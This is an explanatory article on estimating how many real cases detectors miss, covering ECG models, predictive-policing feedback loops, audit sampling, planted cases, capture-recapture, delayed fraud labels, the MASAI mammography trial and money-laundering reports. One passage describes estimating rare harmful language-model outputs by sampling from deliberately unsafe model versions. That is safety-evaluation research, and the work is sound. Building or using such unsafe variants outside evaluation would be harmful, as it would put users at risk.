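A model trained on the tested patients learns that a normal ECG indicates higher risk than an abnormal one. That is correct for the tested patients, but the model will rank everyone else's risk in the wrong order.

The researchers then trained separate models for different diagnoses on ECGs from a Chongqing hospital, where every patient in the dataset had an angiogram. They applied these models to the untested American patients.

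| What the model learned to detect | AUROC for cardiac events, untested patients |
|---|---:|
| **Heart attack from a fully or almost fully blocked artery** | 0.709 |
| **Heart attack with a classic ECG pattern (STEMI)** | 0.693 |
| **Heart attack without that pattern (NSTEMI)** | 0.680 |
| **Any acute coronary syndrome** | 0.517 |
| **Unstable angina** | 0.310 |

Among the tenth of patients the unstable angina model scored lowest, 34.3% had a cardiac event, compared with 5.7% of those it scored highest. Unstable angina made up about 70% of the acute coronary syndrome cases in the training data, which probably explains why the combined model was nearly useless.

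Schubert and colleagues tested weighting as a remedy in a simulation where they knew which patients had the disease. The AUROC among untested patients was 0.378, both without weights and with weights based only on information available to the model. It rose to 0.638 when the weights also used the extra clinical sign that had prompted testing, which a real analyst often won't have. Training only on disease visible in the input worked equally well, but it requires labels that separate visible disease from disease that isn't visible.

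The study could not establish how many of the untested patients had acute coronary syndrome, because nobody examined their arteries. Cardiac events are a weak substitute, since many missed cases never lead to one and some events have other causes. Switching to cardiac events as the outcome may also explain part of the reversal. Even among patients who had a catheter examination, the unstable angina model scored only 0.402 when the researchers judged it by cardiac events. The study therefore gives clearer evidence that models trained on tested patients fail than of how much selective testing contributed to that failure.

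### When confirmed flags train the next detector

Organisations often retrain a detector on the cases their staff have confirmed, so the cases staff never check can distort the next version. Suppose the 1,000 real cases in the running example are of two equally common kinds, and the detector catches 490 of one and 410 of the other. If the developers label every unflagged case as harmless, the next training set will include 90 mislabelled cases of the second kind. The new detector may then miss more cases of that kind, and staff who check only its flags won't notice.

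Ensign, Friedler and colleagues built a simple model of this process in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017). A city has two neighbourhoods and one police officer. An urn holds red balls for the first neighbourhood and black balls for the second, in proportion to the crimes on record in each. Each day someone draws a ball, puts it back, and sends the officer to the matching neighbourhood. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. The officer can't discover any crime in the other neighbourhood that day.

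Suppose first that both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate. The mix of balls in the urn still won't reliably settle at half and half. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run split of the officer's time is equally likely, from nearly all in one neighbourhood to nearly all in the other. If it starts with 609 red balls and seven black ones, the officer will probably keep spending about 99% of the time in the first neighbourhood indefinitely.

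Now suppose a visit uncovers a crime 10% of the time in one neighbourhood and 11% in the other. Ensign and colleagues prove that the officer will eventually spend all their time in the second. When the second neighbourhood gets 90% of the visits, it supplies (0.9 × 0.11) / (0.9 × 0.11 + 0.1 × 0.10), or 90.8%, of the newly discovered crimes. Its share of new discoveries is always slightly higher than its share of past ones, so its share of visits keeps rising.

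But "eventually" can mean a very long time. Chance fluctuations aside, if the urn starts with ten balls of each colour, it takes nearly 800 years of daily patrols for the second neighbourhood to get two-thirds of the visits. The loop is much faster when crime rates differ more and the system discards old data. Ensign and colleagues simulated this with figures for drug crime in Oakland, California. Police had recorded 609 incidents in one area and seven in another, but estimates of drug use suggested that the first had only about 1.6 times as much drug crime. The first area should have received 61% of the patrols, but within 1,000 simulated days it was getting all of them.

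The remedy is a form of inverse-probability weighting. If police spend 90% of their time in one neighbourhood, the system discards 90% of the crimes they find there and 10% of those they find in the other. If crime rates are equal, the two neighbourhoods then contribute equally to the data. In the simulations, this brought patrols close to the correct split. The method requires a record of how likely the system was to send police to each neighbourhood, and police must keep visiting both.

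Crimes that residents report also weaken the loop, because residents can call from a neighbourhood with no patrol. When reported and discovered crimes count equally in the Oakland example, the urn formula gives the busier area about 66% of patrols, which is much closer to the correct 61%. But that assumes residents everywhere report the same share of crimes. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that reporting varies by area and type of crime, and that their remedy may fail as a result.

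Later work supports that concern. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation based on Bogotá in which the software learned only from victims' reports, with no patrol data. The software still predicted too few hotspots in districts where victims report less often.

Some evidence also counts against the most pessimistic reading of the urn model. *A debiasing technique for place-based algorithmic patrol management* (2024) notes that arrests are only one of several kinds of data in current systems, so a model that learns from discovered crimes alone exaggerates the feedback loop. A randomised trial in Los Angeles, published in 2018, compared days when software chose the places to patrol with days when human analysts did, and found no significant racial difference in arrests. Semsar and colleagues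 object that the trial didn't examine where patrols would concentrate after long use. The analysts may also have shared the software's bias, which the comparison would then not reveal.

Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore to compare predictive software with hot spots policing, an older method that sends officers to places with many past crimes. Both developed feedback loops. The software was more accurate and on average less biased over the 300 days, but its bias grew faster, so it might do worse over a longer period. In some versions of the simulation, the extra patrols went to White neighbourhoods, contrary to what earlier studies of other cities had found. A city that replaced the software with hot spots policing would still send officers where they had found crime before and learn little about the places they seldom visited.

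## Estimating how many real cases were missed

To learn how many real cases a detector misses, staff have to check some of the cases it didn't flag, and picking them at random is fairest. In the running example, 100 of the 989,110 unflagged cases are real. Checking 3,000 unflagged cases at random would take staff 1,500 hours, at half an hour each, and they would have a 74% chance of finding no real cases.

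Even when random checks of unflagged cases find no real ones, the result still puts an upper limit on the estimated share that are real. If that share is p, the chance of finding none in n random checks is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np). That chance drops to 5% when np is about 3, so if n checks find none, p is below about 3/n with 95% confidence (the *rule of three*).

After 3,000 checks with no finds, the rate of missed cases is probably below one in 1,000. But one in 1,000 of 989,110 cases is 989, so recall could be anywhere from 48% (900 / (900 + 989)) to 100%.

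Even a larger audit usually can't show that a detector meets its recall target unless the detector is much better than the target. To show that recall is at least 90%, staff would need to make about 29,700 checks without finding a missed case. The detector in the example has a recall of exactly 90%, so staff would find three missed cases on average in that many checks, and would find none only 5% of the time.

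### Checking every flag and a sample of the rest

Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026) describe a full procedure for this kind of audit in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*. The procedure is for algorithms that search health records for patients with a particular outcome. Reviewers read the records of all flagged patients and of a random sample of the others.

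Say the reviewers confirm *a* real cases among the flags. They then check *m* of the N₀ unflagged cases and find *c* real ones. Each unflagged case had a chance of m/N₀ of being in the sample, so each find stands for N₀/m cases:

estimated missed cases = c × N₀ / m

estimated recall = a / (a + estimated missed cases)

This is inverse-probability weighting again, but the organisation sets each case's chance of being checked in advance. The analyst doesn't have to guess why staff checked some cases and not others, so verification bias doesn't arise.

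The estimate is right on average, but a small audit can't come close to the truth in any single attempt. These are the possible results of 3,000 random checks in the running example, where the true recall is 90%:

| Missed cases found | Chance | Estimated missed cases | Estimated recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **0** | 74% | 0 | 100% |
| **1** | 22% | 330 | 73% |
| **2** | 3% | 659 | 58% |

An honest report therefore needs an interval as well as an estimate. Tang and colleagues first calculate the variance of the estimated number of missed cases, where q is c/m:

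variance = N₀² × (1 − m/N₀) × q(1 − q) / (m − 1)

The term (1 − m/N₀) shrinks as the sample grows and reaches zero when the sample includes every unflagged case, because nothing is left to estimate. Multiplying the square root of the variance by a / (a + estimated missed cases)² gives the standard error of recall. The last step is to calculate the interval on the log-odds scale and convert it back, which keeps both ends between 0% and 100%.

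If staff in the running example checked 50,000 unflagged cases and found five real ones, they would estimate 99 missed cases and a recall of 90%, with a 95% interval of 79% to 96%. To narrow the recall interval to about five percentage points either way, they would need around 110,000 checks, which would take 55,000 hours, ten times as long as investigating all the flags.

The variance formula fails when reviewers find no missed cases, because it gives a variance of zero. Tang and colleagues then use the largest number of missed cases that would still leave a 2.5% chance of finding none. This is more cautious than the rule of three, which uses 5%. If 3,000 checks find no missed cases, there could still be about 1,210 of them, and recall could be as low as 43%.

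The researchers tested the procedure on records from Duke University's health system. An existing algorithm searched for signs that breast cancer had returned, such as chemotherapy, radiation and expensive scans. Reviewers had read the records of all 3,336 eligible patients, so the researchers knew the algorithm's true recall among those with long enough follow-up. They could then simulate a review of only a sample, and repeat this 500 times.

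| Cancer returned within | Patients analysed | Unflagged records in each sample | True recall | Range of 95% of the estimates |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **3 years** | 2,503 | 125 | 63.0% | 45% to 87% |
| **4 years** | 2,051 | 150 | 64.7% | 49% to 94% |
| **5 years** | 1,649 | 175 | 67.9% | 56% to 85% |

The estimates were one to three percentage points too high on average, and the intervals contained the true recall at least 97% of the time. But a hospital would run the method only once, and might report a recall of 45% or 87% for the same algorithm. Only 1.7% of the unflagged patients had a recurrence within three years, so a sample of 125 records contained about two of them, and finding one more or one fewer changed the estimate a lot. Real cases are much rarer in the running example, where only one unflagged case in 9,900 is real.

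The procedure also assumes that reviewers are always right, but even a small error rate can greatly distort the estimate when nearly every case in the sample is ordinary. Suppose reviewers wrongly confirm one ordinary case in 1,000. Among the 50,000 unflagged cases, they would confirm about 50 ordinary ones along with the five real ones. The organisation would then estimate 1,088 missed cases and a recall of 45%, half the true recall. A second reviewer could recheck all 55 confirmed cases in about 28 hours, which seems well worth doing given that the first review took 25,000 hours.

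### Sampling by score

Missed cases are rarely spread evenly among the unflagged ones. Many detectors give each case a score, and a missed case may well have scored just below the threshold. Suppose 80 of the 100 missed cases in the running example are among the 20,000 highest-scoring unflagged cases. If staff check a random 3,000 of those 20,000, they will find about 12 real cases, compared with an average of 0.3 if they sample from all the unflagged cases. Each of the 12 represents about 6.7 real cases in the high-scoring group, which gives an estimate of 80 for that group, with a margin of error of about 40 either way.

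The other 20 missed cases are among the remaining 969,110. Another 3,000 checks there would find none of them 94% of the time, and the upper limit from the rule of three would then be 969 missed cases. So after 6,000 checks, recall could still be as low as about 46%. The organisation has found 12 more real cases and has a much better idea of what its detector overlooks, but it is hardly any more certain about the worst case. To rule out 969 missed cases without more checks, it has to assume that real cases become rarer as scores fall, but the scores are what it is trying to test.

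This affects how staff should divide their checks. The usual rule, *Neyman allocation*, assigns checks to each group in proportion to its size multiplied by how much its outcomes vary (their standard deviation). If staff knew where the missed cases were, the rule would put only about 1,340 of the 6,000 checks just below the threshold and 4,660 in the rest. Real cases are much rarer in the rest, but each one found there stands for hundreds. The standard error of the estimated number of missed cases would be about 72, compared with 83 for an even split and 128 for plain random sampling.

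In practice, staff don't know where the missed cases are. Tang and colleagues tried a version in which reviewers first read 75 randomly chosen unflagged records. If the results suggested a worthwhile gain, they used Neyman allocation to divide the remaining reviews among five risk groups. This happened in 12% of the samples for three-year recurrence and 46% for five-year recurrence. Compared with plain random sampling, the typical error in the recall estimate was slightly smaller at four years but slightly larger at three and five. Even knowing each group's miss rate exactly would have cut the variance by only 7% to 19%, because the risk score did not separate the missed patients well from the rest.

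Scores have helped more at Pinterest, the image-sharing platform. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. This share roughly measures what enforcement misses, because users mostly don't see content the platform has already removed.

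Pinterest samples items at random, and an item's chance of selection rises with its views and its risk score. Pinterest adds a small constant to every score so that even the least suspicious items can be selected, then weights each selected item by the inverse of its chance of selection. The score affects only how likely an item is to enter the sample. A language model, which Pinterest checks against human reviewers, labels whether each sampled item breaks the rules.

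In a year of daily use, the samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples based on views alone. In a simulation with 10,000 checks, using the score made the interval 46% narrower. Plain sampling would need three to four times as many checks to produce an interval that narrow.

But relying too heavily on the score makes the estimate less precise. When Dobi and colleagues raised the scores to the fourth power, concentrating the sample on the most suspicious items, the interval became 2.9 times as wide as with the ordinary score. The 10,000 checks then gave only about as much precision as 100 equally weighted ones, because a single violation with a low score could change the estimate so much. Pinterest looks for days when a few heavily weighted items dominate the estimate, and experts review those items before the company accepts a sudden rise as real.

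A poor score does less damage, as long as the weights are right. When the researchers made the simulated score less accurate, the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth, but the interval became up to 63% wider. But the weights correct only for how items enter the sample, not for mistakes in judging them. *Estimation of Rare Event Prevalence in Online Platforms* (Leipus, 2026), a master's thesis based on simulations, found that targeted sampling can add bias if the classifier's error rates or threshold don't suit the true base rate.

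### Making rare events more common

People who test AI models can generate as many new cases as they like, which fraud investigators can't. Even so, plain random sampling is expensive. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, put the cost at about 100/P samples to estimate a probability P with a relative error of 10%. For an event that happens once in 100,000 tries, that is 10 million samples. The reason is that the relative error is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of finds, so the tester needs 100 finds. In the running example, 100 finds would be every missed case there is. (Because the number of cases is finite, checking half of them would be enough.)

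*Importance sampling* reduces the number of samples needed by drawing from a process in which the event is more common, then weighting the results to correct for the change. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues use it to estimate how often a language model gives a harmful answer to a particular query. They create unsafe versions of the model that give harmful answers more often, and sample from those.

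For example, suppose the ordinary model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe version once in 10. A sample of 500 answers from the ordinary model would have only about a 5% chance of including even one harmful answer, while 500 from the unsafe version would include about 50. If each of those 50 was 1,000 times as likely to come from the unsafe version as from the ordinary one, each counts as a thousandth of a harmful answer. Together they add up to 0.05 harmful answers in 500, or one in 10,000, which matches the ordinary model's rate.

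In tests of misuse and misalignment, Angell and colleagues matched the estimates from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. The main weakness is that the unsafe version must be able to produce every kind of harmful answer the ordinary model might. If the ordinary model has a failure that the unsafe version almost never shows, 500 answers will probably include no example of it, and the estimate will be too low.

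*Subset simulation*, the technique that Wang and colleagues build on, divides the problem into steps instead. A one-in-100,000 event becomes five steps of about one in 10 each, and the tester generates new cases at each step from those that came closest to failure. With 20,000 samples per step, this takes about 100,000 samples instead of 10 million. But the technique requires a measure of how close a case is to failing, and an unsuitable measure can lead the search away from the failures.

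Both techniques weight the results from new cases, which the tester must be able to produce at will. A bank can't use them to study fraud by its customers, because it can't produce more real cases.

### Random tax audits

The United States Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has used random audits for years to estimate how much tax people fail to report. Most IRS audits target returns that look likely to be wrong, but its National Research Program divides taxpayers into groups by income and the credits they claim, and chooses returns at random within each group. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) puts the number of returns chosen this way at about 15,000 a year, although it had been falling.

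Research audits cover a return almost line by line, while ordinary audits focus on particular issues. The IRS weights the results to represent all taxpayers and uses them to estimate the *tax gap*, the difference between what people owe and what they pay. Henderson and colleagues cite an estimate of $441 billion. The IRS also uses the research audits to train the score that helps it choose targets for ordinary audits. Leaving the ordinary audits out of the training data reduces the risk of a feedback loop like the one in predictive policing.

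A sample of 15,000 returns can give a precise estimate if errors are common. If a quarter of returns were wrong, auditors would find about 3,750 and could estimate the share to within 0.7 percentage points. If only one return in 1,000 were wrong, as in the running example, they would find about 15, and the estimate could easily be off by half. Some misreporting is hard to find even in a thorough audit, so the IRS makes statistical adjustments for it.

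Honest taxpayers bear much of the burden of research audits. If three-quarters of returns were correct, more than 11,000 people a year would go through a detailed examination despite having done nothing wrong. According to the tax blog Don't Mess With Taxes, Erin Collins, the National Taxpayer Advocate, suggested in reports to Congress in 2021 and 2022 compensating people whose research audits led to no change in their tax. That seems fair, since a small number of people go through these audits to produce a better estimate that benefits the whole country.

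Henderson and colleagues, some of whom work at the IRS, studied whether the same audits could both recover unpaid tax and measure the tax gap. Suppose 10,000 high-risk returns understate tax by an average of $5,000, and 90,000 low-risk returns by an average of $200. The tax gap is then $68 million, and the agency can do 1,000 audits. If it audited only high-risk returns, it would recover $5 million but learn nothing about the $18 million missing from the low-risk ones. If it chose returns at random, it could estimate the total but would recover only about $680,000. With 700 high-risk audits and 300 low-risk ones, it would recover about $3.6 million and could still estimate the total, because each high-risk audit would represent about 14 returns and each low-risk audit 300.

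Their method, *Adaptive Bin Sampling*, lets the agency adjust this compromise. A model first predicts how much extra tax an audit of each return would produce. The agency can automatically audit a few returns with the highest predictions. It groups the rest into bins with similar predictions, draws a bin at random, favouring those with higher predictions, and then picks a return at random from that bin. One setting controls how strongly the draw favours these bins. Raising it recovers more tax but makes the estimate of the gap less precise. Since the agency knows every return's chance of selection, it can weight the results as Pinterest does.

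The researchers tested the method on research audits from 2006 to 2014, treating them as the whole population. It recovered about as much tax as methods that focused on revenue, and its estimate of the gap was unbiased, though more variable. Methods that always chose the returns with the highest predictions and used the model to estimate the rest recovered a lot of tax but gave substantially biased estimates. Adding even a small share of random audits greatly reduced that bias but didn't guarantee an unbiased estimate.

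The methods that recovered more tax also tended to select more high earners and fewer people whose tax didn't change after an audit, so a combined system might reduce the burden on honest taxpayers. Some burden would remain, because an agency has to audit some returns that look honest to measure what it misses among them. The test used completed audits, so it couldn't show whether taxpayers might behave differently once they learned how a new system chose them.

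### Planted cases

An organisation can also create real or realistic cases itself and see whether its system catches them. Each *planted case* provides information about recall, because the organisation knows the truth in advance. If a detector catches about 90% of planted cases, around 140 are enough to estimate that share to within five percentage points. A random audit would need about 110,000 checks for the same precision.

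Airports use a technique called threat image projection to estimate how often screeners miss threats. Software inserts the image of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, and the screener has to spot it. Afterwards the screener sees a message that the threat was artificial, so nobody searches the passenger because of it. The airport can then calculate what share of the inserted threats each screener catches.

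The result applies to the screener, not the whole checkpoint. The inserted weapon never went through the machine, so the test can't measure whether the machine would have produced a clear image of it. Screeners may also learn to recognise pictures that the software reuses. To test the whole checkpoint, the airport would have to send someone through with a dummy weapon in a bag, which takes more time and allows far fewer tests.

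Britain's National Physical Laboratory used people as planted cases in a test of police facial recognition that it published in 2023. About 400 volunteers whose faces were on a watchlist walked past police cameras among the public. At the setting the laboratory tested in most detail, the system recognised them 89% of the time. The Metropolitan Police's false alert statistics don't include this figure. If each of the force's 962 arrests followed a correct alert, and the cameras recognised 89% of the people on the list who passed them, about 120 others on the list walked past without setting off an alert.

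However, the 89% may overstate current performance. With a watchlist of 10,000 people, the same setting produced a false alert for about one in 6,000 passers-by, more than 50 times the rate in the force's annual report. Better software might explain part of the difference, but so might a stricter threshold, which would also miss more people on the list. A force that quotes the 89% alongside the much lower false alert rate is probably combining the best results from two different settings.

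Volunteers may also be easier to recognise than suspects. An organiser can take clear photos of them shortly before the test, while police may have only an old picture of a wanted person. Volunteers also have no reason to look away from the camera or avoid the street. If the cameras recognised only 60% of the people police were looking for, 962 correct alerts would mean they missed about 640 people instead of 120.

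It is difficult to make planted cases as hard to catch as natural ones. A bank could replay last year's confirmed frauds, but those are frauds somebody managed to find. In the earlier example with obvious and subtle cases, an organisation that planted only obvious ones would conclude from its 900 correct flags that it had missed about nine cases, when it had missed 100. Planted cases are most useful for showing that a detector fails on a known kind of case, or has stopped working since the last test. They can't show how it performs on kinds of fraud nobody at the bank has thought of.

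### Overlap between two channels

If two separate channels find real cases, the overlap between them gives another estimate of how many there are in total. Biologists use this method, called *capture-recapture*, to count wild animals. For example, they catch some fish in a lake, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch. If a tenth of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about a tenth of all the fish.

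In the running example, the detector finds 900 real cases. Suppose customer complaints lead to 200 real cases, and 180 of these are also among the detector's 900. The detector caught 90% of the cases that customers reported, so if those are typical, its recall is 90%. The estimated total is

900 × 200 / 180 = 1,000

Together the two channels found 920 different cases, so about 80 remain that neither found. With 200 complaints, the total probably lies between about 960 and 1,050. The method is appealing because the organisation doesn't have to check a random sample of unflagged cases.

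The calculation assumes that cases found by one channel are no more likely than the rest to be found by the other. This assumption often fails because both channels find the same easy cases. Suppose there are 1,000 real cases, 500 obvious and 500 subtle, and the detector catches 495 of the obvious ones and 405 of the subtle ones. If customers report 180 obvious cases and only 20 subtle ones, the detector will also have caught about 194 of those 200. The estimated total is then about 926, and the organisation will believe that its detector missed 26 cases instead of 100.

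Many pairs of channels share easy cases like this. A loud gunshot is more likely both to trigger a microphone and to prompt a 911 call, and a large tumour is easier for both software and a radiologist to detect. One channel may also supply cases to the other. If a bank phones customers about flagged payments and records their answers as complaints, the overlap will be large even if the detector misses most fraud.

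The opposite error occurs when the channels tend to find different cases. If customers mostly reported the subtle cases that the detector is most likely to miss, the overlap would be smaller and the estimate too high. The estimate would also be too high if staff failed to match shared cases because of misspelt names or wrong dates. Missing 18 of the 180 matches would raise the estimated total from 1,000 to 1,111.

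The organisation can sometimes correct for easy cases by estimating the obvious and subtle cases separately. In the example above, the obvious cases give 495 × 180 / 178.2, or 500, and the subtle ones give 405 × 20 / 16.2, also 500, so the total is again 1,000. (The overlaps aren't whole numbers because they are averages.) But this requires a record of what makes a case subtle, and the estimate for the subtle half uses only 20 complaints. A third channel, such as a random audit or reports from another bank, can show whether two channels overlap more than chance would explain.

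Even with several channels, the method can't count cases that none of them could find. A small fraudulent charge may look ordinary to the software, and a cardholder who never reads the statement won't report it. If the bank has 300 frauds like that, the overlap between flags and complaints will be the same as if it had none.

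## Outcomes that come late, never come, or are changed by the response

Random audits and planted cases help only if staff can find out what happened in the cases they check. Sometimes they can't, because the outcome hasn't happened yet or nobody will ever report it. An organisation's response to a flag can also prevent the outcome that would have proved the flag right.

### Waiting for cardholders to complain

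Suppose the million cases in the running example are one month's card payments, and the bank relies on cardholders to dispute charges they didn't make. If 60% of the disputes arrive within a month, the bank will by then have learned of 540 of the 900 frauds it flagged. It will calculate a precision of 5.0% instead of 8.3%, because the other 360 correct flags still look false.

| Time since the payments | Disputes received | Flagged frauds known | Apparent precision |
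|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **1 month** | 60% | 540 | 5.0% |
| **3 months** | 90% | 810 | 7.4% |
| **6 months** | 99% | 891 | 8.2% |

The usual remedy is a *waiting window*, a fixed period that must pass before the bank scores a month's flags. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) notes that card issuers set a deadline for chargebacks, which reverse payments that cardholders dispute. A bank therefore knows the longest it might have to wait.

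A bank that can't wait for all the disputes can estimate the final figure by dividing the early figure by the share of disputes that normally arrive in that time. For example, 5.0% divided by 0.6 gives 8.3%. But if disputes come in more slowly than usual, and only half arrive in the first month, the early figure drops to about 4.2% and the same calculation gives 6.9%. The bank may then blame the detector, even though it hasn't changed.

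Early recall figures can be too high. If the bank phones cardholders about flagged payments, it confirms the 900 flagged frauds within days, but it learns of the 100 it missed only through disputes. After a month it knows about 60 of those and calculates a recall of 93.8%. The figure drops to 90% once the other 40 disputes arrive.

According to *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), a delay in getting answers only postpones the score if neither the length of the wait nor which cases get an answer depends on the detector or the truth. With card payments, both depend on the detector and the truth, because flagged payments get a phone call and genuine payments rarely lead to a dispute.

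Real delays can be shorter than in this example. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) reports that, in a working system, only 1% of defrauded cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day, but a large majority were blocked within a week to ten days. More than 90% of the cards had another payment within a day of the first fraud. A bank can use those later payments to reassess the first one long before the cardholder complains.

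Waiting longer gives a more accurate score for a detector, but by then the bank may have stopped using that detector. If developers release a new version every month and wait six months for disputes, they will have released several newer versions before they know how well the first one worked.

Fraudsters change their methods too. Suppose they find a trick in March that cuts the detector's recall from 90% to 60%, so that it misses 300 more frauds a month. With a three-month window, the bank can't measure March's recall until the end of June, by which time the detector has missed about 1,200 extra frauds. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* explains that, until the outcomes arrive, the bank can notice the change only if the mix of payments also looks different.

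Comparing months at the same age gives an earlier warning. In this example, precision measured one month after the payments would fall from 5.0% to 3.4%, and the bank could see the drop at the end of April. It wouldn't know whether the detector had got worse or disputes had slowed down, but it would have reason to investigate two months sooner.

### The Swedish MASAI trial

In breast cancer screening, outcomes take years to appear. The Swedish MASAI trial counted interval cancers, those found between screenings, to compare AI-supported reading with standard reading, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results.

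Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of the two methods. In the AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on the images. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one read the rest.

The researchers could count the cancers found at screening fairly quickly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, reports interim rates for the first 80,033 women of 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.1 without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The figures for the whole trial were 6.4 and 5.0, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, and AI support reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

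Finding more cancers doesn't prove that the programme missed fewer. The researchers had to follow the women for two years to check whether it had, and they published the results in January 2026, nearly five years after the first woman joined.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women** | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| **Interval cancers** | 82 | 93 |
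| **Interval cancers, per 1,000 women** | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| **Recall (sensitivity)** | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| **False positive rate** | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but this could be chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial aimed to show that AI support did not increase interval cancers by more than 20%, and it narrowly succeeded. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases", which is true of the count but stronger than the statistics support.

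The rise in recall was statistically significant, but it came mainly from finding more cancers at screening rather than from missing fewer. The percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI support and 262 without, a difference of 76, while the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its recall would still have been 78.4%.

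Some of the extra cancers might otherwise have been found at the next screening, and some might never have made the woman ill. But the European Cancer Prevention Organization's panel thinks the extra cancers suggest a real benefit, because most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The next screening round could help settle this. If screening would have found the AI group's extra cancers later anyway, that group should have fewer new cancers in the next round.

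Interval cancers are also an imperfect measure of what radiologists miss. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, by Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), radiologists looked again at the screening images of 119 women in Switzerland who later had an interval cancer, and found visible signs of cancer in only 37. The other 82 tumours may have been invisible at the time or may not have existed yet.

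The MASAI trial compares two ways of organising radiologists' work. It doesn't measure the accuracy of the AI alone, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram. Researchers usually test software alone by running it on old mammograms whose outcomes they know. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* did this in Norway and found an AUROC of 0.928 for a recent version of the software that MASAI used.

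MASAI used an older version. In the Norwegian data, the older version gave its top score to a smaller share of the cancers found at screening than the newer one did (87.1% compared with 93.5%), but to almost the same share of interval cancers. The trial's main result may therefore hold for the newer version, but the trial didn't test that version.

Gommers, the lead author, said in a statement quoted by the medical journal AJMC that the results potentially justify using AI to ease radiologists' workload. The evidence supports this modest claim well, since the programme did at least about as well on interval cancers with far less reading.

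### Reports of suspected money laundering

Banks use software to flag transactions that might be money laundering. If staff investigate and remain suspicious, the bank sends a *suspicious activity report* to the government. FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that collects these reports, counted 4.8 million of them in its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

The bank rarely learns whether it was right, so it can score its detector only against its staff's decisions to file. That score measures how well the detector agrees with the staff.

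*Bank Secrecy Act* (2022), from GAO, Congress's auditor, explains why so little information comes back about how reports are used. Most law enforcement agencies don't record which reports they use. Investigators may read more than 100 for one case and find only some of them useful. Their systems also don't link reports to arrests or convictions, and no law or regulation defines "use" of a report. Prosecutors avoid citing the reports in court filings because the reports are confidential.

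A law passed in 2021 required the Justice Department to give the Treasury yearly statistics on how often the reports contributed to arrests and convictions, and how much time passed before someone used them. The department's first attempt, in January 2022, contained none of these figures. Officials told GAO that tracking them with current systems would be prohibitively expensive.

Most of the figures FinCEN does publish start from investigations instead of reports. In fiscal 2025, 11.7% of the investigations opened by the tax authority's criminal division began with a bank filing, and 88.6% concerned someone who had at least one filing. Those percentages don't measure what share of the 4.8 million reports anyone used, because an agency could find a report on every suspect even if it never opened 99% of the reports.

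A filing on a suspect may not have helped the investigators. Banks must also report every cash transaction above $10,000, however innocent, and two-thirds of the tax investigators' main suspects had such a report. In some cases, the investigation may have prompted the bank's suspicion.

FinCEN also gives FBI figures that allow a rough lower estimate of the share of suspicious activity reports that are useful. People under investigation in five FBI programmes appeared in about 20,000 reports in fiscal 2025, or 0.4% of that year's total. The true share is probably higher, because hundreds of other agencies search the database and some reports become useful later.

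FinCEN's survey of about 1,400 users is more positive, with 91% saying the data are valuable for detecting and deterring crime. But FinCEN warns that low response rates may limit the survey's usefulness. The users were also rating the database as a whole, which can be valuable even if most of its contents are not.

The best American evidence on how many reports officials open is about routine cash reports. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that businesses filed about 167 million of these in ten years, and that law enforcement agencies had accessed 5.4% of them through FinCEN's portal. That figure excludes reports that some agencies read on their own systems. Access is also a poor measure of use, because an official may download 5,000 reports at once and read none of them, or read the key details in a list of search results without leaving a record.

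Cash reports don't depend on anyone's suspicion, so the 5.4% can't be applied to suspicious activity reports. But the cash report data do show that reports can become useful years after filing. Agencies had accessed 5.7% of the cash reports within three years of filing and 7.6% of the oldest ones within nine years.

Germany and Switzerland publish figures closer to the outcome of a suspicion.

| Country | Suspicion reports in 2025 | What the authorities counted in 2025 |
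|---|---:|---|
| **United States (fiscal year)** | 4.8 million | About 20,000 reports naming people under FBI investigation in five programmes |
| **Germany** | 374,693 | 1,669 court decisions or indictments among 41,743 replies from prosecutors |
| **Switzerland** | 21,087 | 1,375 cases sent to prosecutors, using 4,414 of that year's reports |

The German figures come from PayTechLaw's *FIU Annual Report 2025*, a summary of the official report by the country's financial intelligence unit. Prosecutors said in about 96% of their replies that they had dropped the case. Some of those suspicions may still have been correct, because prosecutors also drop cases they can't prove. The unit says investigators often use its information to pursue the crime that produced the money, such as fraud. PayTechLaw objects that the official report has no solid data on how often this leads to a successful prosecution.

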